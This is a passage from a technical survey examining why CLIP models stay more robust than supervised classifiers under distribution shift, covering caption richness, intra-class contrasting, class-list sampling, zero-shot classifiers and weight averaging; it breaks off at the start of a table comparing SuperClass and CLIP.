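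2. Let $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i t_i^\top - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} x_i t_j^\top$, which estimates how each part of an image varies with each part of its caption. The loss becomes $-\langle M, S\rangle + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert M\rVert_F^2$, where $\langle M, S\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. This is smallest when $M = S/\rho$, provided the embeddings have enough dimensions.

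For an image with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$, the similarity is therefore approximately

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{j}\sum_{k} C_{jk}\, z_j\, z'_k,$$

where $C_{jk}$ is the covariance between feature $j$ in the training images and feature $k$ in their captions. This is the central lemma of the paper. If images with grass tend to have captions about cows, grass in a new image raises its score for "cow". What the captions mention determines the covariances, and so determines which features the model uses.

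### Cows on grass

The first example has two equally common classes, cows ($y = 1$) and some other animal ($y = -1$), and two features. The core feature describes the animal and varies around $y$ with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{core}}$. The spurious feature describes the background and varies around $a$ with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$, where $a = 1$ means grass and $a = -1$ means something else. In the training data, $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$. Xue and colleagues test the model on the true distribution, where the background is independent of the animal. Cows differ from one another more than patches of grass do, so $\sigma_{\text{core}}$ is larger than $\sigma_{\text{spu}}$.

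If every caption describes everything in its image, the covariances are

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 & 2p-1 \\ 2p-1 & 1+\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A prompt such as "a photo of a cow" mentions only the animal, so its features are $(1, 0)$. Apart from the constant $1/\rho$, an image's score for "cow" is

$$(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,z_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}},$$

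and the model predicts "cow" if this is positive.

The extra $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ comes from what Xue and colleagues call intra-class contrasting. CLIP's loss moves an image of a cow away from the captions of other cows, which requires learning how that cow differs from the others. A supervised classifier has the same target for every cow, so it tends to rely on features that hardly vary within the class, such as the grass.

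With the illustrative values $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{spu}} = 0.1$ and $p = 0.95$, the weight on the animal is $1 + 1 = 2$ and the weight on the background is $2 \times 0.95 - 1 = 0.9$. The average score is 2.9 for a cow on grass and 1.1 for a cow elsewhere, both with a standard deviation of about 2.0. The model correctly classifies 92.6% of cows on grass and 70.9% of the others, for an average accuracy of 81.7% on the true distribution. The paper's general theorem gives the same figure.

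The table compares this with other rules for the same data (accuracy in per cent).

| Rule | Weight on animal | Weight on background | Training distribution | True distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all captions describe the individual animal | 2 | 0.9 | 91.5 | 81.7 |
| CLIP, half of the captions do | 1.5 | 0.9 | 93.0 | 80.0 |
| CLIP, captions only name the class | 1 | 0.9 | 94.9 | 75.5 |
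| Background only | 0 | 1 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| Animal only | 1 | 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

The weight on the animal is $1 + \pi\sigma_{\text{core}}^2$ if a caption describes the individual animal with probability $\pi$. (The theorem has $\pi^2$, but its proof has $\pi$.) Richer captions thus lower accuracy on the training distribution a little and raise it on the true distribution, which increases effective robustness. Descriptions of the grass make no difference, because the prompt mentions only the animal and so only covariances with what captions say about the animal matter.

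For supervised classifiers, Xue and colleagues rely on a theorem by Sagawa and colleagues about classifiers with enough weights to use the background for most training images and memorise the exceptions. Such a classifier correctly classifies at most two thirds of images from the true distribution, and at most one third of images with a misleading background. But the theorem requires the background to match the class in more than 99.95% of training images, so it does not cover the 95% used here. The 50% in the table is for a hypothetical classifier that ignores the animal.

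In the paper's comparison with an almost perfect correlation and $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$, CLIP's accuracy is at least 81% and the classifier's is at most 67%, where no model could exceed 85%. On the training distribution, the classifier leads by about 99% to 94%, so better accuracy there cannot explain CLIP's lead.

Richer captions explain only part of the gap in the table. CLIP still reaches 75.5% accuracy when its captions only name the class. A supervised classifier trained by averaging $y_i x_i$, the rule in Nguyen and colleagues' model of mixed sources, would have the same weights of 1 and 0.9, and therefore the same accuracy. Rich captions add about 6 points to this accuracy. The other 25 points of CLIP's lead over the background-only rule come from how the weights are learned.

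The model also makes a strong assumption about what captions describe. It uses a single number to represent both whether the animal is a cow and how this particular cow looks, so any description of an individual cow strengthens the feature that identifies cows. Many real descriptions are about separate properties. A caption that mentions that the cow is brown gives CLIP a reason to learn about colour, which may not help distinguish cows from other animals. If the model had separate numbers for colour and species, the same calculation would leave the weight on species at 1.

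### Trees without leaves

Xue and colleagues call their second mechanism inter-class feature sharing. Suppose every training image of the class "tree" has green leaves, while some images of wolves have a bare tree in the background. If the captions of the wolf images mention the trees, CLIP can learn that trees need not be green. A supervised classifier has only the label "wolf" for those images, so it learns nothing about the class "tree" from them.

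The mathematical version has $m$ pairs of opposite classes. Each pair has a core feature, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a spurious feature of strength $\alpha$. In training, the two features always have the same sign in images of that pair, just as trees and green leaves appear together in the example. In the true distribution, their signs are independent. Features of the other pairs, which represent the background trees, also appear in every image, at a fraction $\beta$ of their full strength and with independent signs.

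By the lemma, the score for a class depends on its core feature with weight $(1+(m-1)\beta^2)/m$ and on its spurious feature with weight $\alpha/m$. Background appearances add $(m-1)\beta^2$ to the first weight and nothing to the second, because trees and green leaves are unrelated in images of other classes. With enough classes, the core feature wins. CLIP then classifies every image in the true distribution correctly, whereas the classifier's accuracy is at most

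$$50\% + \frac{2}{(1+\alpha^2)(1-\beta)^2-8}.$$

In the paper's example, $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, so this limit is about 55%. With the same values, CLIP can be perfect only if $m$ is more than 1,792, which means about 3,600 classes in total.

Captions do not usually list everything in the background. If they always mention the main object but each other feature only with probability $\pi$, CLIP's accuracy is 100% when

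$$\pi > \frac{(1+\beta)\alpha^2-1+\beta}{(1-\beta)\beta^2(m-1)},$$

and at most 50% when $\pi$ is below this threshold. With 3,000 pairs of classes and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the threshold is about 60%. Captions that are only labels have $\pi = 0$, so they never reach it, and CLIP is then no more robust than the classifier.

The sudden jump from 50% to 100% occurs because every feature in the model has a fixed strength and there is no noise. Real captions would probably have a more gradual effect. The threshold is also high for this choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and nobody knows which values would describe real photographs. The theorem shows that rich captions can make CLIP robust, but not how much they do so in practice.

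### Tests on digits and photographs

Xue and colleagues first tested the theory on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had one of three shades of blue behind them, and 99.5% of the high digits had one of three shades of red. In the test, all six colours were equally likely for any digit. The captions were lists of 200 numbers, one of which described the digit and another the colour. A rich caption gave the exact digit or shade, and a poor one gave only the average for its group.

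The results agreed with the theory, even though the encoders were no longer linear in both modalities and the loss was close to CLIP's own. CLIP was more robust than a supervised classifier when the captions identified the exact digit, but it lost much of its accuracy under shift when they did not. Naming the exact shade in the captions made little difference. The supervised classifier had the highest accuracy on test images that resembled the training data.

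The experiments on real images used two datasets. The first, MSCOCO, has photographs of everyday scenes with captions by paid annotators and labels for 80 kinds of object. The second is a subset of Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a web collection from which Xue and colleagues selected 296,801 images in 316 ImageNet classes. They measured accuracy under shift as the average over ImageNet and five of its variants, including ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and used accuracy on held-out images from the training source as the reference.

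| Question | What Xue and colleagues trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is CLIP's loss more robust than cross-entropy? | A small network on top of OpenAI's trained CLIP encoders, in 11 widths | Yes, on both datasets |
| Do rich captions help? | The same, with captions replaced by labels | Labels gave lower robustness |
| Does contrast within a class help? | A whole CLIP model from scratch, on 25% to 100% of the images | Removing it lowered robustness |

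These comparisons use effective robustness, and the paper plots them as curves without giving exact accuracies. In the first comparison, CLIP and the classifier had similar raw accuracy under shift, because CLIP was less accurate on the reference images. Xue and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with more data. They also trained the small network with SimCLR and with a contrastive loss based on class labels, then added a classifier trained on labels. Both were about as robust as ordinary supervised training and less robust than CLIP.

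Xue and colleagues' test of caption richness is weak evidence about where CLIP's robustness came from. OpenAI had already trained the encoders on 400 million images and captions, and the test kept them frozen, so the image encoder could recognise sketches before the experiment began. Replacing captions with labels changed only how the small network adapted the encoders' embeddings. The result does show that rich captions help to preserve robustness when someone adapts a trained CLIP model.

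The third experiment avoids this problem because it trains the whole model. It supports intra-class contrasting, which would be useless if all captions in a class were identical. But it changed the loss, not the captions, so it does not test caption richness directly. Xue and colleagues had seen no clear effect of intra-class contrasting with the small networks, and suggest that these networks had too little capacity to show it.

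### Descriptive captions and accuracy

Richer text helps CLIP in another respect. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, which learns from images alone. They trained both on the same images, with the same ResNet-50 architecture and the same random image alterations. They evaluated each image encoder by freezing it, training a linear classifier on its outputs for each of 12 labelled datasets, and averaging the accuracies.

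Santurkar and colleagues distinguish descriptive captions, which could stand in for the image, from complementary ones, which add what the image does not show. People who post photographs on Flickr seldom describe what is visible in them. The researchers scored captions with BLIP, a model that can evaluate and generate captions, and found MSCOCO's the most descriptive, followed by those in Conceptual Captions and then the Flickr titles in YFCC. One image-caption pair from MSCOCO was worth about two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

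To separate the effect of the text from that of the images, the experiment kept the same images and used BLIP to generate new captions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Text in training | Conceptual Captions, 100,000 images | YFCC, 100,000 images | YFCC, 500,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SimCLR) | 55.9 | 55.5 | 55.4 |
| Original text | 53.1 | 34.7 | 58.8 |
| One BLIP caption per image | 53.7 | 54.8 | 61.8 |
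| Five BLIP captions per image | 57.8 | 58.8 | not reported |

The new captions raised accuracy by 20 points with 100,000 YFCC images but by only 3 points with 500,000, so a larger dataset largely made up for poor captions. The benefit might be smaller still with OpenAI's 400 million pairs.

Varied wording lowered accuracy, whereas descriptiveness raised it. Santurkar and colleagues built artificial captions from MSCOCO's object labels. Training CLIP on captions that listed every object and always used the same word for it gave 59.2% accuracy, compared with 57.5% for one human caption per image. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the artificial captions left out some objects, and to 56.6% when they also switched between synonyms. Human captions outperformed the complete, consistent ones only when CLIP trained on five per image, which gave 61.3%. A complete list of labels can therefore be more useful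 than a natural sentence, even though the sentence has richer language.

Xue and colleagues cite this study as evidence that rich captions help, but it doesn't measure effective robustness. The linear classifiers were trained on labelled examples from each test dataset, and none of the datasets was chosen to test a change of visual style. Better captions may simply have produced a better model, which would also be more accurate under distribution shift, but no more than the baseline predicts. Two earlier sets of experiments, by Fang and colleagues and then by Feuer and colleagues, point to this explanation. In both, extra words in the captions raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

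### Rewritten captions under natural shifts

Newer language models can write long, detailed captions for any image, and several studies since 2025 have trained CLIP on such captions. Few of these studies test CLIP under natural distribution shift, and those that do usually change something besides the captions.

*VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) combines long captions with data in which written instructions describe how to change one image into another. Its model scored 89.4% on ImageNet-R and 61.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 87.8% and 59.6% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The average over these two sets, ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A rose by only 0.2 points, so the model must have lost about 2 points in total on the last three sets, which contain photographs. These results could reflect a small gain in effective robustness to renditions. The long captions and instruction data were added together,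 so either could be the cause.

*RealSyn* (2025) reports that a model trained on web images with a mixture of real and synthetic text gets better zero-shot results on ImageNet's variants than models trained on YFCC or LAION. The images differed as well as the text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the captions.

Accuracy under shift can also improve without any new text. In *AspectCLIP*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP on the original captions of Conceptual Captions and added loss terms that make distances between images agree with distances between their captions. These terms are stricter for captions on similar subjects. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. An improvement on these test sets is therefore not by itself evidence that captions were the limiting factor.

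Yao and colleagues motivate their method by noting that a caption usually describes one aspect of an image, and that the aspect varies. In their example, one picture of an aeroplane has a caption about the aircraft, while a similar picture has a caption that mentions only digital art. Longer captions that describe style without naming the object would not help CLIP connect a drawn aeroplane with a photographed one.

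In fine-tuning, detailed captions have improved accuracy only slightly over templates. Enomoto and Yamaguchi (2026), in *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write three captions of about 50 words for each training image, on its general appearance, shape and texture. When they fine-tuned CLIP on 12 datasets with a ResNet-50, average accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 81.5% for contrastive fine-tuning on class templates and 77.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on labels. Most of the improvement over labels therefore didn't depend on detailed captions. With a vision transformer, the lead over templates was only 0.2 points, and the caption method also used a different loss. These accuracies are on ordinary test sets, and the paper's tests under shift use small photographs and corrupted versions of them, not drawings.

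Other work tests adversarial robustness, which is resistance to images altered slightly to fool the model. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet images altered in this way. Averaged over 16 other datasets, CLIP was more robust to such attacks when fine-tuned with detailed captions than with class labels. This result is not evidence about natural shifts, but they also tested the models on unaltered images, including sketches and renditions (accuracy in per cent).

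| What guides the fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 63.3 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| CLIP's original image embeddings, no text | 50.6 | 35.6 | 57.0 |
| Original embeddings and detailed captions | 51.9 | 38.5 | 56.9 |

The model fine-tuned with captions beat the one fine-tuned with labels on both shifted sets, despite being 11 points less accurate on ImageNet. But the version fine-tuned without any text did equally well on renditions and was only 2.9 points behind the caption model on sketches. That version kept its embeddings close to CLIP's original ones, so the main benefit probably came from preserving what CLIP had already learned.

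*Robust Onion* (2026) studied a different task, locating objects in degraded images from a written description, and found that more expressive training text had little effect on robustness. It compared three training sets that describe MSCOCO photographs, with text ranging from simple expressions to elaborate ones. Poor image quality is a different problem from a new visual style, so this result is weak evidence about sketches.

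### Drawings with template captions

In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, only the ImageNet photographs had text written by people, and all the DomainNet images had template captions. If richer captions explain why CLIP recognised more sketches than the classifier when both were equally accurate on photographs, the benefit must have carried over from text about photographs.

Richer captions could give CLIP this advantage through inter-class feature sharing. A Flickr caption might mention a penguin in a photograph whose label is something else, which would help CLIP separate penguins from snow and ice. The classifier could not learn this because it has only one label per photograph. A model that recognises penguins by their shape should do better on sketches of them.

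Some of the results fit this account. The seen-class bias in the CG mixtures comes from a misleading cue, image style, similar to the cues that Xue and colleagues study. CLIP's average lead in accuracy was larger in these mixtures than in Natural-only, and the classifier led in Leave-out-domain, where the test style was absent from training. However, CLIP could also have relied less on the misleading cue because its captions contain words for style, an explanation that doesn't require rich captions.

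The theory gives less reason to expect rich captions to help when a cue is missing than when it is misleading. A line drawing of a cow on white paper has no scenery, so its spurious feature is 0. In the earlier example, the score for "cow" is then $2z_{\text{core}}$ if CLIP trained on rich captions and $z_{\text{core}}$ if it trained on class names. These scores have the same sign, so both models make the same predictions and are right 84.1% of the time. Many sketches and Quickdraw drawings have empty backgrounds, so rich captions would have to help on them in some way the theory leaves out, perhaps by teaching CLIP more about shape.

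The photographs' captions also probably lack the kind of richness that matters in the cow example, which is description of the object. Kempf and colleagues joined each photograph's title, tags and description to make the text as descriptive as possible. But the text still came from Flickr, and Santurkar and colleagues found Flickr titles to be the least descriptive of the three kinds they compared. For instance, "Reflected Duck" and the tag "lake" give some information about the scene but almost none about how the duck looks.

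A comparison between studies also fits poorly with the caption explanation. CLIP had no robustness advantage when trained on ImageNet-Captions alone, but it did lead on sketches in Natural-only, where the added DomainNet photographs had template captions. Captions were therefore poorer on average in the experiment that favoured CLIP, the opposite of what we would expect if only caption richness mattered. The test classes and images also differed, so this does not show that poorer captions help.

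The experiments with other base datasets do not settle whether richer captions explain CLIP's advantage. The captions in Conceptual Captions are more descriptive than Flickr titles, and some name both object and style. One, for example, describes a thumb on a smartphone screen and calls the image a simple sketch. CLIP recognised more sketches when Kempf and colleagues used Conceptual Captions as the base dataset, but this changed the images as well as the captions, and there is no classifier to compare CLIP with.

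### An experiment that varies only the captions

No study has varied caption richness while keeping a diverse mixture of domains fixed. DomainNet would be suitable for this, because its images have labels and a captioning model could describe them. An experimenter could train CLIP several times on the same images, changing only the text. For a sketch of a penguin, the versions might be:

| Version | Example caption |
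|---|---|
| Class name | "a penguin" |
| Class name and style | "a sketch of a penguin" |
| Description | "a sketch of a penguin with raised flippers and a dark back" |
| Mismatched description | The description of another penguin sketch |

The baseline would be a supervised classifier trained on the same images, with accuracy on photographs as the reference. If CLIP already leads in effective robustness with class names alone, rich captions are not needed to explain the lead. If the lead appears only with style words, a very small amount of extra text is enough to produce it. If the lead grows with real descriptions but not with mismatched ones of the same length and vocabulary, that would be good evidence that richer captions help explain it.

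Further runs could add descriptions to only the photographs, only the drawings, or both. This would show whether text about photographs can improve the recognition of drawings, as it must have done if caption richness explains Kempf and colleagues' result. They estimate that their experiments took about 25,000 hours in total on consumer graphics cards, so training a few more versions of the smaller models should be feasible.

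The captioning model would have trained on many images and captions, probably including drawings, and its descriptions could pass some of that knowledge to CLIP. It might also describe photographs more accurately than sketches, in which case richness would still vary with domain. Captions written by people for a few thousand images in each domain would allow a check for both problems.

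## Whether the training task or the classifier explains the advantage

Even if every caption were only a class name, CLIP would differ from a supervised classifier in two ways, either of which could make CLIP more robust. During training, CLIP compares each image with the captions in one batch, while the classifier compares it with every class on its list. At test time, CLIP's class vectors come from text, while the classifier's come from labelled images.

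### Telling apart only the classes in a batch

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied robustness to class imbalance. Web datasets contain far more images of T-shirts than of barn spiders, and a model trained on them tends to do better on common classes and to predict them too often. To measure this bias, the researchers calculated the rank correlation of class frequency with the model's accuracy on each class and with how often the model predicted it. CLIP models trained on web data were less biased than supervised classifiers.

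To find out why, Wen and colleagues trained CLIP and classifier ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-Captions, with the same image alterations and the same scaling of embeddings and class vectors. CLIP was less biased even when its captions were templates that only named the class. One remaining difference was the number of classes compared at each training step. A batch of 1,024 images contains about 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so CLIP trained on templates separates only those 600, while a classifier always separates all 1,000.

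They then trained classifiers on a shorter list of classes at each step. The list held the classes in the batch and, if there was room, others drawn at random, with common classes more likely to be drawn. This reduced the bias to about the level of CLIP trained on templates. Shorter lists reduced it more, and the best length was around 100 classes.

Wen and colleagues suggest that when the correct class is rare, a short list leaves out most of the common classes that would otherwise dominate it. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let $p(k \mid x)$ be the probability that a training image $x$ belongs to class $k$, and let $r_k$ be the probability that class $k$ is on the list when it is not the correct answer. The correct class is always on the list. If the other classes join it independently, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $k$ for an image $x$ and a list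 $S$:

$$P(k \mid x, S) = \frac{p(k \mid x)/r_k}{\sum_{j \in S} p(j \mid x)/r_j}.$$

Dividing by $r_k$ favours rare classes. A rare class is seldom on the list by chance, so its presence is evidence that it is the correct answer. A model trained on such lists learns to score rare classes higher, and it still does so at test time, when every class is on the list.

Suppose one class makes up 1 in 100 training images and another 1 in 10,000, and a test image is too blurred to give any clue to its class. An ordinary classifier favours the common class by 100 to 1. In batches of 1,024, the common class is almost always present and the rare one about 10% of the time. Dividing each class's frequency by its probability of being present reduces the ratio to about 10 to 1. With shorter lists of classes, even common classes are often missing, which reduces the ratio further. The calculation also fits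 the finding that drawing the extra classes uniformly worked slightly less well than drawing them by frequency.

The method works without text. DINO, which trains only on images, compares them with 65,536 learned vectors that act somewhat like classes. When Wen and colleagues trained DINO on imbalanced web images, using a random quarter of these vectors at each step raised its average accuracy on 12 other datasets from 56.7% to 60.0%. Training on ImageNet's balanced images gave 60.8%.

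### Captions, image variety and extra classes

Besides batch size, the caption text also affected class bias. When Wen and colleagues added descriptions and tags to the titles in ImageNet-Captions, CLIP became more accurate and less biased. With the least descriptive text, it was about as biased as CLIP trained on templates.

To test the effect of image variety, the researchers used LAIONet, a subset of LAION whose captions match ImageNet classes. A filter keeps an image only if its caption is similar enough to the definition of the class. Loosening the filter admits more varied images of each class, and CLIP trained on these was less biased even though the number of images stayed the same. However, web data also increased the bias because some classes have far more images than others. CLIP was less biased when the researchers resampled LAIONet to match the class frequencies of ImageNet-Captions.

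Adding YFCC-15M images of things outside the class list also made CLIP less biased on ImageNet's classes, while a classifier could not use these images because they had no label. Some of what CLIP learns from other images may carry over to rare classes. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes that appeared fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M's captions, and CLIP trained on that collection classified 12 of them with at least 50% accuracy.

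### From class imbalance to distribution shift

None of these experiments measures robustness to sketches or other unfamiliar images. Wen and colleagues tested mainly on ImageNet validation images, and a model that doesn't favour common classes could still fail on drawings. Reducing the preference for common classes could plausibly raise effective robustness, though, because a model relies more on how common each class is when an image is hard to recognise. The preference should therefore lower accuracy more on sketches than on photographs.

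The evidence from ImageNet-Captions weighs against a large effect. Fang and colleagues found that CLIP and classifiers trained on this dataset followed about the same line on most natural shifts, although Wen and colleagues found CLIP clearly less biased on the same data. But the classes are much more balanced in ImageNet-Captions than in web collections, where the effect could be larger.

The mechanism might also be relevant to the seen-class bias, in which a model learns that sketches never show the classes missing from its training sketches. Wen and colleagues created a similar problem by removing every training image of 50 ImageNet classes. They gave a classifier fixed class vectors from OpenAI's text encoder, so even the missing classes had sensible vectors, but it still failed on nearly all of them. When they also shortened the list of classes at each training step, the classifier did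 about as well on the missing classes as a CLIP model with the same text encoder. The model learns to avoid the missing classes from every training image when the full list is used, but a class with no images should never appear in lists drawn by frequency, so the model does not learn to avoid it.

The same thing may happen with sketches in Kempf and colleagues' mixtures, but this is only a hypothesis. Penguins appear there as photographs, so "penguin" would often be on the list when the model trains on a sketch of something else. If each batch contains 60% of the classes, CLIP trained on class names would still learn from sketches to avoid a given class in 60% of batches on average. A classifier with 100 of its 895 classes on each list would do this far less often. Training such a classifier on the CG mixtures would test the hypothesis. If it is right, the classifier's accuracy on sketches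 should rise more there than in Leave-out-domain, which has no sketches from which to learn the false rule.

The effect on CLIP's lead would probably be small, because Kempf and colleagues tested for the bias and found little sign that the classifier was more biased than CLIP. Shorter lists might help the classifier more by correcting its uneven classes, such as its many dogs and few penguins.

### Replacing the classifier made from text

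CLIP's classifier is easier to study separately because a researcher can replace it without changing the image encoder. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI's researchers replaced it with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, which reduced CLIP's effective robustness to that of the best earlier ImageNet models. Accuracy rose noticeably on ImageNet-V2 but fell on several other shifted test sets.

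*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compared this with fine-tuning, which also trains the image encoder on ImageNet. The table shows the paper's results for OpenAI's largest CLIP model, with accuracy in per cent. The last column is the effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 in percentage points, calculated from these accuracies and a baseline with slope 0.9225 and intercept −0.4896 in logits. The baseline comes from *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021), which fitted it to ordinary ImageNet models.

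| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Effective robustness, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | +5.8 |
| Trained linear classifier | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | +0.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | −0.1 |
| Zero-shot and linear classifier, averaged | 83.7 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 79.7 | +2.8 |
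| Zero-shot and fine-tuned, averaged | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 79.9 | +1.8 |

The first two models have the same image encoder, so only the classifier can explain the difference between them. Training the classifier on labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 8.6 points. An ordinary model that improved this much would gain about 11 points on ImageNet-V2, but CLIP gained only 5.3 and lost almost all of its effective robustness there.

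The trained classifier kept most of CLIP's advantage on renditions, scoring 85.3% on ImageNet-R, less than 4 points below the zero-shot model. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored 44.7% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The ability to recognise drawings and paintings must therefore be mostly in the image encoder, as would be expected if it came from training on such images.

Part of the drop in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 may come from the mismatched reference test set that Shi and colleagues warned about, because fitting a classifier to ImageNet removes the mismatch. The drop from fine-tuning the whole model is harder to explain this way, because average accuracy on the five shifted sets also fell, from 73.4% to 68.6%.

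Unlike a supervised classifier with a fixed list of classes, a classifier made from text can also adapt to a new list. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP was more robust when they built a separate classifier from each test set's class names than when they used one classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and pooled its predictions. In Wortsman and colleagues' tests, using ObjectNet's own class names raised zero-shot accuracy on that dataset by 2.3 points. This flexibility explains a small part of some of CLIP's results.

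### Zero-shot classification without text

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether the classifier has to come from text. They used a model that Google had trained as an ordinary classifier on JFT, a private collection of labelled images. They matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand so that the model could classify ImageNet's images without training on them. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was about the same as zero-shot CLIP's, although its accuracy on ImageNet was about 5 points lower.

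This model was trained without captions, a text encoder or a contrastive loss. Andreassen and colleagues conclude that zero-shot use plays a significant role in CLIP's effective robustness. Their result shows that a supervised model can match CLIP's effective robustness on one test set of photographs, but it is not evidence about sketches. The reference mismatch also applies to the JFT model.

During fine-tuning on ImageNet, the effective robustness of JFT models rose, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end, none was left on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models trained on ImageNet from scratch had no such peak. In similar experiments on CIFAR-10, the peak was higher when the pretraining data were larger and more diverse. So a model can gain effective robustness from labelled images and, much like CLIP, lose it through fine-tuning.

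Forgetting alone does not seem to explain the loss. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, which reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept accuracy at 63% but preserved no additional effective robustness. Keeping ImageNet's list of classes during fine-tuning did not help either.

The best way to fine-tune may depend on the data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods across six training domains. It reports the lowest out-of-distribution robustness for training only a linear classifier (61%) and the highest for fine-tuning the whole model (73%). Fine-tuning on photographs also gave lower robustness (64%) than fine-tuning on infographics (73%) or Quickdraw drawings (72%). For CLIP on ImageNet, by contrast, training only a linear classifier gave higher robustness than fine-tuning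 the whole model. An encoder that handles drawings poorly may gain from training on them, while CLIP's encoder already handles them well, so fine-tuning can reduce its robustness more.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to recover some of the lost robustness. They average each weight of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

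$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The average of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models, with $\alpha = 0.5$, was more accurate than either on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets. Its mean accuracy under shift was 76.9%, compared with 68.6% for the fine-tuned model and 73.4% for the zero-shot model. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 recovered only partly, to 1.8 points, because ImageNet accuracy also rose, which raised the baseline.

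It is easiest to see why averaging helps when only the linear classifier has changed. Both models then give an image the same embedding $z$, and averaging the weights also averages the scores:

$$\big((1-\alpha)W_0 + \alpha W_1\big)z = (1-\alpha)W_0z + \alpha W_1z.$$

Suppose that, for a sketch of a cat, the zero-shot classifier gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 2, while the trained classifier gives them 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2.5, so the combined prediction is "cat", matching the more confident classifier. Wortsman and colleagues found that the trained classifier was more confident on ImageNet's photographs and the zero-shot one was more confident under distribution shift, so the combined prediction tends to follow whichever classifier is more accurate on those images.

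This explanation does not apply to averaging whole networks, because a network's outputs are not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually gives a useless model. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks apparently works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and stays in a region where accuracy remains high along the line between the two sets of weights.

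Robustness after fine-tuning also varies more than the single row in the table suggests. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who looks only at ImageNet accuracy could therefore pick a much less robust model without noticing.

Fine-tuning can also harm models other than CLIP, and weight averaging can reduce that harm. It helped a vision transformer trained on JFT's labels, without contrastive training on text. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the model's accuracy under shift was 2.2 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, with almost no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) has since applied the method to language models, where it preserves the variety of answers that fine-tuning tends to reduce.

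### Caption words as class labels

Another way to separate the training task from the captions is to keep the captions and replace the contrastive loss with a classifier's cross-entropy. *CatLIP* (2024) did this by using words from the captions as class labels. Its models did about as well as CLIP on tasks such as object detection, and CLIP took 2.7 times as long to train.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, went further and used every word or word fragment in a caption as a label. Their method, SuperClass, has no text encoder. A linear layer gives each of about 49,000 fragments a score $x_c$ for the image, and the loss is

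$$L = -\sum_{c}\hat y_c \log\frac{e^{x_c}}{\sum_{c'}e^{x_{c'}}}.$$

The target $\hat y_c$ is zero for fragments not in the caption. For the others, it is proportional to $\log\big(|D|/(1+n_c)\big)$, where $|D|$ is the number of captions in the dataset and $n_c$ is the number that contain fragment $c$. Suppose that out of a million captions, "a" occurs in half, "lake" in 10,000 and "duck" in 1,000. A caption of these three words would have targets of about 0.06 for "a", 0.38 for "lake" and 0.57 for "duck". The weighting keeps common words from dominating, as short class lists do in a different way.

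Huang and colleagues trained SuperClass and CLIP on the same images from DataComp-1B, a public collection of more than a billion image-text pairs from the web. The table gives their ImageNet accuracy in per cent, with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels and with zero-shot classification.

| Image encoder | Training images seen | CLIP, linear | SuperClass, linear | CLIP, zero-shot | SuperClass, zero-shot |
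|---|---|---|---|---|---|
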